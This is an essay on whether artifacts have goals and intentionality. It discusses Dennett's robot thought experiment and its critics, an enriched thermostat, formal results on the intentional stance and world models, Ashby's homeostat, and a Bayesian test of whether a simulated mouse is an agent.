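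Those who think artifacts have only derived intentionality would say the robot only behaves *as if* it planned and decided. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) describes a parallel view about action, on which a machine's agency is at most an extension of its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. That is plausible for a rover that carries out a plan from Earth, but harder to accept for a robot that has abandoned its owner, because the owner never had the aim that the robot supposedly extends.

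### From the robot to human beings

Dennett argues only that if the robot doesn't have original intentionality, then neither do we. His story adapts the biologist Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution, in which organisms are "survival machines" for their genes. Genes can't look for food or run away from predators, but they persist if they help to build bodies that can. Those bodies may develop interests that conflict with the spread of the genes, as when people decide not to have children.

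In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An artifact has only derived intentionality, however sophisticated it is.
2. The robot is an artifact, so its intentionality derives from the purposes of its designer.
3. Natural selection designed human beings to preserve their genes, much as the sleeper designed the robot to preserve the sleeper.
4. No difference between the two cases makes our intentionality original while the robot's is derived.
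5. Human intentionality is therefore derived as well.
6. When intentionality is derived and more than one interpretation is well supported, no deeper fact decides between them.
7. So there is sometimes no deeper fact about what a person means.

Dennett says we can still call our intentionality real, as long as we recognise where it came from. In his view, a shopping list in someone's head gets its meaning from its role in a larger scheme of purposes, just as a list on paper does.

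Dretske rejects the premise about artifacts, at least for machines that learn. He distinguishes the functions people assign to a device from those its states acquire as it learns about its surroundings. In a letter to Dennett, he wrote that "we could (logically) create an artifact that acquired original intentionality", but not one that had it from the start. On his view, the robot would probably acquire some over its first days or years of service. People acquire theirs the same way, he holds, so it doesn't come from natural selection.

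Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period of learning, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and the period afterwards, when it can be mistaken. It is hard to see where to draw that line. Dennett adds that if trial and error during a lifetime can give states their own functions, then trial and error over generations should be able to do the same for innate states. Dretske replied that there are no innate beliefs. That is consistent, but it implies that if two robots responded identically to every threat, only the one that had learned to do so would have original intentionality.

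Searle rejects the comparison between natural selection and a designer. As Kroes explains, Searle thinks all functions depend on observers, including the function of the heart. Hearts pump blood, but when we say they are *for* pumping blood, we bring in the value we place on survival. Evolution therefore has no purposes to pass on to us. Searle also doesn't think an artifact lacks original intentionality just because someone made it. He accepts that a manufactured machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think, and denies only that running a program is enough for thought.

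Dennett replies that natural selection can favour a trait for one reason and not another, without foresight and without representing anything. Hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because of the rhythm they make. This doesn't depend on what anyone values, because a silent heart that pumped well could have spread, while a rhythmic one that pumped nothing could not. But Searle can accept this account of why hearts spread and still deny that it gives them a purpose. Dennett's claim that purposes don't have to come from a conscious designer is right only if facts of this kind are enough for a purpose.

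Fodor also rejects the comparison, because he thinks natural selection contains no representations and so can't be the source of ours. *Granny versus mother nature*, Dennett's later reply, argues that this misses the main attraction of Darwin's theory, which is that it can explain how meaning arises in small steps from things without meaning. If meaning had a beginning, something like this must be true, because the first thing with meaning can't have got it from an earlier one. But this doesn't show that the steps were the ones Dennett describes.

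Fodor instead traced the meaning of our thoughts to an asymmetry in what causes them. Suppose someone mistakes a cow for a horse and says "horse". Cows can cause this mistake only because the word is already connected with horses, whereas horses would prompt the word even if cows never did. The two-bitser has no such asymmetry, since a disc of kind K would trigger it even if quarters had never existed. This would explain why people can be wrong by their own standard but the device can't. Dennett objects that the asymmetry doesn't show that "horse" means *horse* and not *horse or similar-looking four-legged animal*. He thinks Fodor could exclude the broader meaning only by relying on introspection or on the facts about design that Fodor wanted to avoid.

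The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker gave a reason to treat people and robots differently even if both have designers. In Berkich's reconstruction of her 1981 argument, an agent must be able to form intentions, forming an intention requires thinking of oneself in the first person, and no amount of information processing can produce that ability. Berkich replies that the requirement is too strict for people. A caveman might not escape a sabre-toothed tiger if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree." He only needs to represent himself in some way and connect climbing with safety, and a robot might be able to do that too. Baker later allowed that a dog can reason from its own point of view about where to dig for a bone, without any concept of itself.

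Burge and Saul Kripke resist the last part of the argument, about deeper facts. Kripke accepted that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, but found it bizarre to suppose that people lack direct access to what they mean by "plus". Dennett replies with a case adapted from Hilary Putnam. A tribe uses "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. Visitors show the tribe acetylene, a related gas, and the people call it "glug". If nothing in their past use of the word or their present dispositions favours "methane" over "gas of this general kind" as its meaning, Dennett thinks there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake.

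He seems to be right about this case, but that doesn't make their goals as uncertain as the meaning of "glug". If they keep their torches away from anything they call "glug", they are trying not to be blown up, whichever gases the word covers.

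## A thermostat given more senses and more tasks

The control unit of a simple thermostat is as easy to reuse as the coin detector that went to Panama. Dennett thinks this is because these devices have few connections to the world. He imagines adding connections to a thermostat to see what changes.

He first gives the thermostat an eye that can pick out people who are huddled and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is. He also gives it some knowledge of geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. He then gives it the tasks of choosing the fuel for the boiler, buying it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and checking the draught-proofing.

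These additions would make the device far more complicated inside, especially if the eye can recognise more than shivering. Dennett says adding ten per cent more inputs tends to increase a system's internal complexity by orders of magnitude. Thirty yes-or-no sensors can produce more than a billion combinations of readings, so nobody could build the device by listing a response to each combination.

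The additions also give each internal state more causes and effects. In the simple thermostat, only the temperature sensor can produce the state we might call "too cold", and that state only starts the boiler. In the enriched one, seeing someone shiver or hearing a complaint can also produce the state, which may lead the thermostat to order oil or inspect the windows. Dennett argues that the state's meaning becomes richer as these connections multiply.

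Extra senses also allow the device to correct itself. When a candle under the sensor gave the simple thermostat a false belief, it had no way to detect the error. The enriched thermostat can compare the sensor's reading with the sight of people shivering. If it then disregards the sensor and starts the boiler, we have some reason to say that the reading was wrong by the device's own standard.

### Which other jobs would it fit?

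According to Dennett, each addition makes the device less suitable for any other job. Suppose someone connects the enriched thermostat to a water tank. A float can replace the temperature sensor, but nothing at the tank corresponds to shivering people, and ordering heating oil doesn't change the water level. After enough additions, we can't imagine anywhere else the device would work, and there is only one sensible way to interpret its states. Dennett compares this to codebreaking, an analogy he takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A very short coded message might have several sensible solutions, but a long one is unlikely to have more than one.

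Dennett says that this interpretation is forced on us "practically (but never in principle)". In principle, the enriched thermostat could regulate the tank if someone connected the two through a translator that turned a low water level into pictures of shivering people and orders for oil into commands to the pump. But the translator would have to simulate a cold house in some detail, so the device would still need something very like its old surroundings.

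A simple count, which is an illustration and not part of Dennett's argument, gives an idea of how fast the alternatives disappear. Suppose a device can distinguish *n* readings and has two possible actions, and that a job makes exactly one action right at each reading. Then there are 2ⁿ ways to say which actions are right. A fixed policy, meaning a rule that always gives the same action for the same reading, fits exactly one of them. With two readings, a thermostat that switches on when the reading is low and off when it is high fits one of the four:

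| Right action when low | Right action when high | A job like this | Does the thermostat fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Heating a room or filling a tank | Yes |
| Off | On | Cooling a room or draining a tank | No |
| On | On | Running a fan all day | No |
| Off | Off | Keeping a machine out of use | No |

With ten readings, a fixed policy fits only 1 in 1,024 possibilities. The proportion of real jobs it fits may be quite different, because real jobs aren't spread evenly over the possibilities. For example, heating a room and filling a tank share a row. Many jobs can also be done with some mistakes. If the device can be wrong at one of the ten readings and still do the job, it fits 11 of the 1,024, or about 1 in 93.

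However, *every* fixed policy fits one of the 1,024. If we chose the actions by tossing a coin for each reading, the resulting box would be as hard to reuse as a carefully designed controller, but nobody would think it was trying to do anything. Narrowing down the possible jobs can therefore help us work out which goal a device has, if it has one, but can't give it a goal.

Unlike the box's responses, the enriched thermostat's all help to keep people warm. Knowing this, we can guess what it will do when it gets an eleventh reading, such as one from a sensor on the front door, whereas for the box we could only toss the coin again. No single mechanical rule covers both buying oil and checking windows, so the enriched thermostat would probably also meet Bennett's unity condition, which the simple thermostat failed.

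### Goals and imagined worlds

McGregor, timorl and Virgo formalise this limit. Their first paper explains the approach informally, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the definitions and proofs. They represent a device as a *transducer*, which gives an output, possibly at random, then receives an input and turns into another transducer that may behave differently. A thermostat that has just registered 17 degrees is therefore a different transducer from one that has just registered 22, because it will do something different next. The definition covers only the device's outward behaviour, not its mechanism.

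A *teleo-environment* is the environment that an observer imagines when interpreting a device, together with its hidden success signal. It is a transducer that takes the device's actions as inputs and returns sensor readings, the reverse of what the device does. The device's policy is optimal in that environment if no other policy is more likely to succeed at least once. If it is optimal, the observer may attribute to the device the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of succeeding there.

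Requiring only one success suits a torpedo better than a thermostat, which has to keep the room warm all winter. McGregor and colleagues mention an alternative in which the device minimises its chance of failing, and they expect similar results to hold.

A teleo-environment combines the goal and the believed world in one object, and the two are hard to separate. The thermostat that an electrician wired to an air conditioner by mistake, for example, drives the room away from 20 degrees. We could say that it wants the room at 20 and wrongly believes that its switch controls a boiler. Or we could say that it knows about the air conditioner and wants the room to be anything but 20. We can't tell from its behaviour which is right, because the same switching is best in both cases.

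Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, usually avoid this problem by assuming they know the environment. McGregor and colleagues instead leave the real environment out of their framework. This lets them attribute a belief in a boiler to a device that has no boiler and, more generally, describe devices that are mistaken about where they are. Dennett is less permissive, because he would want an explanation, such as the electrician's mistake, for any false belief.

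The drawback of this freedom is that a goal can be found for any device whose behaviour involves no chance. To prove this, McGregor and colleagues construct a teleo-environment for each such policy. It produces random readings and gives a three-quarters chance of success at every step, as long as the device does exactly what the policy would do. After any other action, it turns into an environment they call "doom", where success never occurs. The original policy is certain to succeed eventually. A device that departs from it on the first step has already had one chance of success, so it fails a quarter of the time. One that first departs on the third step has had three chances, so it fails 1 time in 64. Since every departure carries some risk of failure, the original policy is the only optimal one.

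This construction also works for the box whose responses were chosen by coin toss. We attribute to the box the belief that any other response would leave it no chance of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever help much in explaining a real agent. They acknowledge that their framework provides no way to judge which attributions are better than others, and suspect that the answer may involve limits on memory and computation.

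### Doorstops and detectives

A related result, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), gives one way to distinguish trivial interpretations from more substantial ones. An observer chooses a "good set" of states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A device is a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay in the good set forever. The paper proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs change consistently as new readings arrive, and according to them the device's goal is always met.

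Even a doorstop passes this test, but it has only one internal state, so the belief we attribute to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore see little reason to take the interpretation seriously. A detective's beliefs change with each clue, and the work depends on a complicated exchange with witnesses and evidence. Virgo and colleagues call the detective highly "intertwined" with the environment but don't offer a measure of this.

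On this approach, a thermostat with a two-position switch and no other internal states could have at most two different beliefs, which puts it close to the doorstop. The enriched thermostat could have more, which puts it closer to the detective. This larger range of possible beliefs captures much of what Dennett's additions achieve, and the coin-tossed box lacks it if it has no memory. But the observer still chooses the good set, so the theorem shows how much the device would have to keep track of if that were its goal, not what its goal is.

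### Learning about the world from the tasks

Dennett's narrowing has a stricter counterpart when we already know the goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can follow many different instructions, each a sequence of sub-goals. It proves that if an agent carries out all of these nearly as well as possible, its policy contains an approximate model of its environment, and it shows how to extract that model by giving the agent choices.

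Suppose the enriched thermostat can follow instructions, and its boiler lights on 70 per cent of attempts. We tell it to make twenty attempts and let it choose whether to aim for the boiler lighting at most *k* times or more than *k* times. Its first action must show which result it has chosen. We repeat this for different values of *k*. "More than *k*" is more likely when *k* is 13 or less, and "at most *k*" is more likely from 14 upwards, so a competent agent will switch at 14. Since 14 out of 20 is 0.7, we can work out the boiler's reliability from the thermostat's choices, without examining the boiler.

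The theorem limits how far such an estimate can be from the true probability *P*. If *n* is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its maximum rate of failure relative to the best possible agent, the error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the boiler and an agent with no avoidable failures, this is about 0.065 when *n* is 101 and about 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

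Richens and colleagues prove that long sequences are essential. If an agent is optimal only for what happens immediately after its first action, its policy may contain no information about the environment's probabilities. The simple thermostat is similar, although it doesn't follow instructions, because it reacts only to the present reading. The same switching rule could work with a fast or slow boiler.

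The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can observe the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires the agent to handle fewer goals. An agent that chooses at random still has to favour the better bet when the difference is large enough, so its choices reveal something about the environment. However, the estimates are less accurate, and the method for random agents requires a failure rate below one half.

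Richens and colleagues point out that the environment, the goal and the policy are linked, so methods like theirs use two of them to work out the third. They use the goals and the policy to find the environment, while inverse reinforcement learning uses the environment and the policy to find the goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo start with only the policy, which leaves many combinations of goal and environment possible. Dennett assumes that a system mostly believes truths about its surroundings and wants what it ought to want, which lets him say that one interpretation is practically forced on us. Without those assumptions, the extra senses and tasks would rule out many interpretations but leave others that are just as consistent with everything the device does.

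### From Winnipeg to Brisbane

Dennett claims that complex devices need a very specific environment. This seems to conflict with Armstrong's criterion, by which a genuine optimiser succeeds in a wider range of environments than a bottle cap does. Dennett's answer depends on whether the device is free to change its internal state.

Suppose the enriched thermostat has spent December in Winnipeg. Its internal state now represents its location as cold, and it has arranged regular deliveries of oil. Someone then fixes that state, so that new readings no longer change it, and ships the thermostat to Brisbane, where it is midsummer. It will continue to buy oil for a house that doesn't need heating. It now depends more on being somewhere like Winnipeg to work properly than a simple thermostat would, since a simple one would leave the boiler off in Brisbane.

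If the device's state isn't fixed, it can find out where it is and cancel the oil. When its environment changes, Dennett writes, "it will notice, in effect", and move into a state that suits the new environment. He calls this relationship a two-way constraint. The device's state at any moment requires a particular kind of environment, and the environment pushes the device into a particular state.

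A device with ten readings and one fixed policy fits one of the 1,024 possibilities counted earlier. If it has sixteen states with a different policy in each, it can fit up to sixteen possibilities, provided it can tell which one it is facing.

The absent-minded driver puzzle shows what a device loses if it can't change state. In McGregor and colleagues' version, a driver with no memory wants to take the second exit from a motorway where all the exits look the same. A driver who always turns takes the first exit, and one who always continues never leaves the motorway. The driver's best strategy is to turn with a probability of one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. A driver who could remember passing the first exit would succeed every time.

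Their framework also describes how a device can suit many environments at first and fewer later. If a device's policy is optimal for some imagined environment, then after it acts and receives a reading, its new policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. For example, we might interpret a newly installed thermostat as believing that it is equally likely to be in Winnipeg or Brisbane. After a week of hot weather, its policy would suit an environment that was almost certainly Brisbane. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, but it also assumes that the device hasn't succeeded yet. The device's goal is to succeed at least once, so its actions matter only if it hasn't already.

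A device that adapts in this way still depends on some features of the world staying the same. Suppose the thermostat has to detect whether it is freezing outside, and one of the signs it uses is frost on the window. This works until someone sprays artificial frost on the glass. If the device receives information about the spray, it should ignore the frost, but to do that its organisation has to reflect that cold causes frost, not the reverse.

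*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. If an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, and knows which change has occurred, it must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The proof only covers decisions that don't affect the environment they are about, so it applies to judging the weather but not to heating a room. Still, it suggests that a device that succeeds in many environments will also fit the world closely, because it fits the causal relationships those environments share.

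New tasks alone may require less knowledge. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. A thermostat with a model of how its house usually behaves could plan for a new goal without information about whether cold causes frost or frost causes cold. It would need that information if somebody changed the frost directly by spraying the windows.

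Dennett thinks the same two-way constraint applies to people. He borrows Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that what its people call water has a different chemical composition. If someone swapped you with your double there, you wouldn't notice, just as the simple control unit can't detect whether it is regulating a room or a tank. But a room and a tank have very little in common, whereas Twin Earth has to match Earth in everything you could detect.

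Unlike the coin detector, which behaved the same way in Panama but had a new purpose, the enriched thermostat changes much of its behaviour in Brisbane, and the best explanation is that it still has its old goal of keeping people comfortable. If someone connected it to a water tank without a translator, we would say that it had stopped working, and would have little reason to say that it now wanted the tank full.

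Dennett is too optimistic, however, when he says that such a device "will operate effectively in the new environment". If the house in Brisbane reaches 35 degrees, the thermostat may be able to detect that everyone is too hot, but it controls only a boiler, so none of its available states can cool the room.

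## Ashby's homeostat, a machine that rewires itself

The thermostat that an electrician wired to an air conditioner by mistake can't correct the error, because it can't change its own connections. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked what sort of thermostat could rearrange its own parts until it held the temperature steady, even if someone had assembled it at random. This was a simplified version of his main question, which was how a brain that works by ordinary cause and effect can learn to behave in ways that are good for the animal.

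Ashby had already built a machine that does something like this with needles instead of temperatures. He called it the homeostat, after "homeostasis", the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for the way a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within limits. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* dates the machine to 1947, and Ashby described it in print the following year.

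### Four needles and four switches

The homeostat has four units. Time's *The Thinking Machine* compared them to storage batteries arranged in a square, each with a small magnet above it that swings like a compass needle.

Each needle carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. The wire picks up a voltage that depends on the needle's angle. This voltage controls the unit's output current, which grows as the needle moves away from the centre. The current flows to the other three units, through coils that push their needles to one side or the other. Moving one needle therefore moves the others, and their movements change the forces on the first. A unit can also feed its output back into itself.

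How the needles respond to a push depends on the polarity and strength of the connections. Polarity determines which way a current pushes the needle that receives it. With some settings, all four needles return to the centre and resist further pushes. With others, the push grows stronger each time it goes round the connections, and the needles swing outwards faster and faster.

Ashby could set each connection by hand or leave it to a stepping switch in the receiving unit. The switch has 25 positions, whose values he took from a published table of random numbers. As long as the unit's needle is near the centre, the switch stays where it is. Once the needle reaches about 45 degrees, the switch moves to the next position, and it keeps moving at regular intervals until the needle comes back. Four switches allow 390,625 combinations, although Ashby noted that they don't all give different values.

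### Two loops

Ashby called a system of this kind *ultrastable*. We can think of it as having two loops. The inner loop is ordinary negative feedback, like a thermostat's. When a needle moves away from the centre, currents from the other units push it back. If this fails and the needle reaches its limit, the outer loop keeps changing the inner loop's wiring until the needle stays within limits.

The outer loop is crude because it doesn't measure how good a setting is, and each new setting is no more likely to work than the one before. The switch moves on from any setting that lets the needle go too far and stops at the first one that keeps it within limits. Ashby compared this to natural selection, since unstable arrangements eliminate themselves and stable ones remain.

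To show how ultrastability differs from plain feedback, Ashby imagined an automatic pilot that keeps an aircraft level. When the aircraft rolls to the right, the pilot moves the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, to roll it back. If a mechanic connected the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary automatic pilot would make any small roll larger until the aircraft turned over. A homeostat with a gyroscope would also make the roll larger at first, but once the roll passed a certain limit, the homeostat's switches would start to move. When they reached a suitable setting, it would bring the aircraft level and keep it there.

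Ashby concluded that one could "safely" connect an ultrastable pilot to the ailerons at random. This is optimistic, because the aircraft may crash before the pilot finds a setting that works. But he was right that the designer of an ultrastable pilot has much less to do. The designer has to specify the limits and supply enough settings, but doesn't have to know which setting is correct.

### Reversing a connection

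One of Ashby's experiments used only two units. He controlled the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 by hand, while the switch in unit 1 controlled the connection back from unit 2. At first the pair was stable. When he reversed the connection he controlled, the needles ran out to their limits, and the switch in unit 1 moved one position. By luck, the new setting reversed the other connection, so the two reversals cancelled out.

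| Stage | Needle 1 pushes needle 2 | Needle 2 pushes needle 1 | Effect of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | The opposite way | The same way | It dies away |
| After Ashby's reversal | The same way | The same way | It grows |
| After the switch moves | The same way | The opposite way | It dies away |

Ashby checked this by pushing needle 2. Before the reversal, needle 1 had followed it, but now needle 1 moved in the opposite direction.

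When he reversed his connection again, the switch had to move three times before the pair settled. The setting from the start of the experiment would presumably have worked, since the second reversal restored the original connection. But the homeostat doesn't store settings that worked, so it has to search again even when its old surroundings return.

Ashby also tested the machine on a problem he hadn't thought of when he built it. With three units running, he joined two of the needles with a light glass fibre so they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again, because the new settings relied on it. A settled homeostat can therefore depend on particular surroundings, like the thermostat whose state was fixed in Winnipeg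 before it was shipped to Brisbane.

Random search also becomes impractically slow in a large system if everything affects everything else. Suppose each unit has an even chance of landing on a suitable setting on each try, and all the units must have suitable settings at the same time. Four units will need 16 tries on average. A hundred units will need about 10³⁰, which at one try per second would take far longer than the age of the universe. If the units could instead find suitable settings one at a time and keep them, a hundred units would need only about 200 tries.

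Ashby recognised the problem and devoted later chapters to systems in which some parts can stay constant for a time while others change. Whether an ultrastable machine reaches its goal in a reasonable time therefore depends partly on its surroundings, especially on whether it can deal with them one part at a time.

### Unit, group or whole

In the two-unit experiment, Ashby suggested treating unit 1 as the organism and the reversal he made as an experimenter's change to its environment. He compared unit 1 to a rat that has learned to find food down the right fork of a maze and then has to run one where the food is on the left.

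Ashby could equally have called unit 2 the organism, or called two of the four units the organism and the other two its environment. He held that the line between organism and environment is partly conceptual and "to that extent arbitrary". If a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, we can count the arm as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery the mechanic has to control. Even a child's tongue is part of the environment of the child's cerebral cortex, which has to learn to chew bread without biting the tongue.

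Abel and colleagues made a similar point about reference frames, but the homeostat shows that there can be physical reasons for where we draw the line between organism and environment. In the two-unit experiment, only unit 1 could change the way it responded, which is a good reason to call it the organism. Ashby could have swapped the roles by resetting some controls on the front panel, but that would have changed the machine, not just his description of it. When all four units are searching, they don't differ in this way. Each is part of the environment of the other three, and an observer can choose whichever division is convenient.

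It is harder to say whether the goal belongs to one unit or to the whole system. Each switch responds only to its own needle, so if we say that unit 1 has the goal of keeping its needle within limits, we can predict when its switch will move. But unit 1 can't achieve this alone, and whether its setting is right depends on the rest of the system. Ashby gave the example of an engine driver who moves to the other side of the cab, where bending the elbow opens the throttle instead of closing it. Similarly, unit 1's original setting became wrong when Ashby reversed a connection elsewhere. He therefore attributed stability to the whole system, the organism and its environment together.

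If we say instead that the whole machine has the goal of centring all four needles, we can predict where it will end up, but no part of the machine responds to all four needles at once. Suppose unit 1 finds a setting that keeps its own needle near the centre but drives needle 3 to its limit. Unit 1 will keep that setting unless changes in unit 3 happen to disturb needle 1. The machine comes to rest only when no needle is far enough from the centre to make its unit's switch move. It seems best to say that each unit has the goal of keeping its own needle within limits, and that all the needles end up centred as a result of these four goals.

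The end state stayed the same when Ashby reversed the connection, wherever we draw the line between the artifact and its surroundings. If unit 1 is the artifact, its surroundings changed and it found another way to keep its needle within limits. If the artifact is the pair of units, Ashby changed its internal wiring rather than its surroundings, and it compensated.

### A new way to the same end

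A plain feedback device corrects disturbances in one way, but the homeostat can switch to another way when a change in its surroundings makes the old one fail. This ability is a useful criterion for separating simple goal-directed devices from more complex ones, partly because we can test for it from the outside by reversing a connection. The homeostat also goes some way towards meeting Kosoy's condition for agency, although it copes with unfamiliar worlds only by trying one setting after another.

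Ashby pointed out that an ultrastable system is no different in principle from an ordinary stable one if we count the positions of the switches among its variables. The homeostat then has eight variables, which follow the same fixed laws throughout. Only someone who watches the needles alone will see the machine change from one pattern of behaviour to another. But under either description, only one of the two automatic pilots can recover from the mechanic's mistake.

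Talk of goals is also more useful for the homeostat than for the thermostat. To calculate which settings the homeostat will end up with, an engineer would need the random values for all 100 switch positions and the details of the connections. But someone who knows only that each unit keeps its needle within limits can predict that the needles will probably return to the centre after Ashby reverses a wire or ties two needles together.

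Bennett might still not be satisfied, because everything the outer loop does follows one mechanical rule: when the needle goes too far, move to the next position. Animals seem to meet his unity condition better. Ashby's first example of an ultrastable organism was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature that the zoologist Herbert Jennings had studied. When Jennings sent a cloud of fine particles towards it, it first bent to one side. If the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed the current of water it uses for feeding, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away.

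*Stentor*'s behavior resembles the homeostat's less closely than Ashby suggests. *Stentor* usually tried these reactions in the same order, and used the ones that interrupt its feeding only after the milder ones had failed. Each reaction is also a plausible way to avoid particles, whereas most of the homeostat's settings have no particular connection with the problem.

### Nothing at stake

*Stentor* can also die if it fails to adapt. Ashby's theory of adaptation is about what he called essential variables, which must stay within limits for an animal to survive. Cutting someone's hair from four inches to one doesn't affect their survival, but a fall in blood pressure from 120 to 30 will soon kill them. Ashby held that an animal has two limits for such a variable. Its behaviour begins to change at the nearer limit, and it dies at the farther one. The homeostat has only the nearer limit. Its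 needles could stay at the ends of their troughs for a week without damaging the machine.

The philosopher Hans Jonas made this kind of objection to cybernetics in 1953. A machine with feedback exists whether it is running or switched off, but an organism has to keep going to exist. Jonas thought this gives organisms needs, and therefore purposes of their own, whereas a machine only carries out somebody else's purposes.

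Later writers developed the idea into a theory of where norms come from. According to Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, a heart is supposed to pump blood at a certain rate because the rest of the body depends on it to do so and the heart depends on the rest of the body. Nothing in the homeostat depends on the needles staying within 45 degrees, a limit Ashby chose. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that cybernetic theories leave out the agent that has the goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, cite Ashby's book as an example of an approach that makes agency too easy to attain. A flame, a thermostat and a cell can all keep themselves in a stable or recurrent state, but only the cell's standards come from its own organisation.

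This is a strong objection to saying that the homeostat's goal matters to the homeostat, but a less convincing argument that the homeostat has no goal. Suppose Ashby had added a fuse that burns out the whole machine if any needle stays beyond 60 degrees for a minute. The machine would then have to keep its needles within bounds to go on working, but its switches would move at the same moments and stop at the same settings as before. If the machine with the fuse is directed towards keeping its needles near the centre, it is hard to see why the machine without the fuse wouldn't be.

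Jonas's successors could reply that a fuse isn't enough, because an organism also produces and repairs the parts that keep it alive. But this is another difference in what the behaviour is *for*, and the end state it is directed towards is the same. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish goal-directedness from agency. They also say that internal purpose, meaning that the parts help to maintain the whole, isn't enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* likewise argues that Ashby built the homeostat to study adaptivity, which is related to the autonomy of living things but distinct from it. In *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos call Ashby's approach "radically incompatible" with the theory of self-producing systems, partly because the two apply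 to different domains.

Some also doubt that self-maintenance can supply the norms that the objection requires. *Life After Ashby* reports a growing consensus that the original theory of self-production does not meet several requirements, including normative ones. *Living systems* argues that the reciprocal relationship between an organism and its environment doesn't justify the teleological terms that some theorists base on it.

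Particular goals don't have to serve survival either. Ashby asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and admitted that this was hard to answer. In the traditional story, Archimedes was too absorbed in a geometrical diagram to save himself. His goal was to finish the diagram, and pursuing it helped get him killed. Defenders of the objection can say that he could have such a goal only because he was a living being with needs, but they then have to explain how those needs make conflicting goals possible.

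Barandiaran and Rama partly explain this by arguing that habits can have norms of their own, beyond those of metabolism, because a habit grows stronger each time someone acts on it. A single habit resembles a parasite more than a subject, but a web of habits that depend on each other can have conditions for its own survival. They also require teleological behaviour to start in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or switch to other strategies, and end appropriately, for instance by registering success.

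The homeostat roughly fits this outline, since its search starts when a needle reaches the limit, moves on from settings that fail and stops when one works. But it lacks the web, because its settings last just as long whether or not it uses them, and none of them helps to keep another in existence.

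## A simulated mouse looking for cheese

A simulated mouse can't starve, so it has no more at stake than the homeostat. But researchers can record everything it does and change its world whenever they like, which makes it useful for trying out definitions. In the simplest version, the mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares, with a piece of cheese to its left or right. It senses which side the cheese is on and moves one square, so its policy only has to cover two situations.

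A mouse that gets the cheese every time may have the goal of getting cheese, or it may just follow an instruction such as "move towards the smell". Researchers have proposed three formal tests relevant to this question, and the tests can give different results for the same mouse.

### A goal or a rule

The thermostat was on the knife edge between an agent and a device because both descriptions of it are about equally simple. *Agents and Devices* turns this kind of comparison into a calculation. An observer starts with even odds that a system is an agent or a device, watches what it does, and applies Bayes' rule:

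P(agent | moves) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

*G* is the probability of the observed moves if the system is pursuing one of a list of goals. *D* is their probability if it is following one of a list of input-output rules. Both are averages, because the observer doesn't know which goal or rule applies, or how often the system makes mistakes.

The paper applies the formula to a larger world, but we can restate it for the mouse. Suppose there are ten trials, with the cheese on each side five times, and the only goal on the list is to get the cheese. If all error rates from 0 to 100 per cent are equally likely, the average probability of a particular sequence of *n* moves with *k* correct is *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!. For ten correct moves out of ten, this is 1/11. A device has a separate response to each situation, so we apply the same expression to each side and multiply. Five correct moves out of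 five on both sides gives 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36.

| What the mouse does in ten trials | *G* | *D* | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cheese every time | 1/11 | 1/36 | 77% |
| Finds it four times out of five on each side | 1/495 | 1/900 | 65% |
| Finds it three times out of five on each side | 1/2,310 | 1/3,600 | 61% |
| Always goes left | 1/2,772 | 1/36 | 1% |

The goal does better in the first row because it covers both situations at once, while the device needs two separate responses that happen to fit together. After 100 perfect trials, the probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 96 per cent.

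The third row is more worrying, because a mouse that tossed a coin would often do about this well. If such a mouse finds the cheese in exactly half of 100 trials, 25 times on each side, the formula gives an 80 per cent probability that it is an agent. This is because a cheese-seeker that makes a mistake half the time is a simpler description than a device with two random responses. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 77 per cent, the same as one that always finds it, because the formula allows error rates up to 100 per cent.

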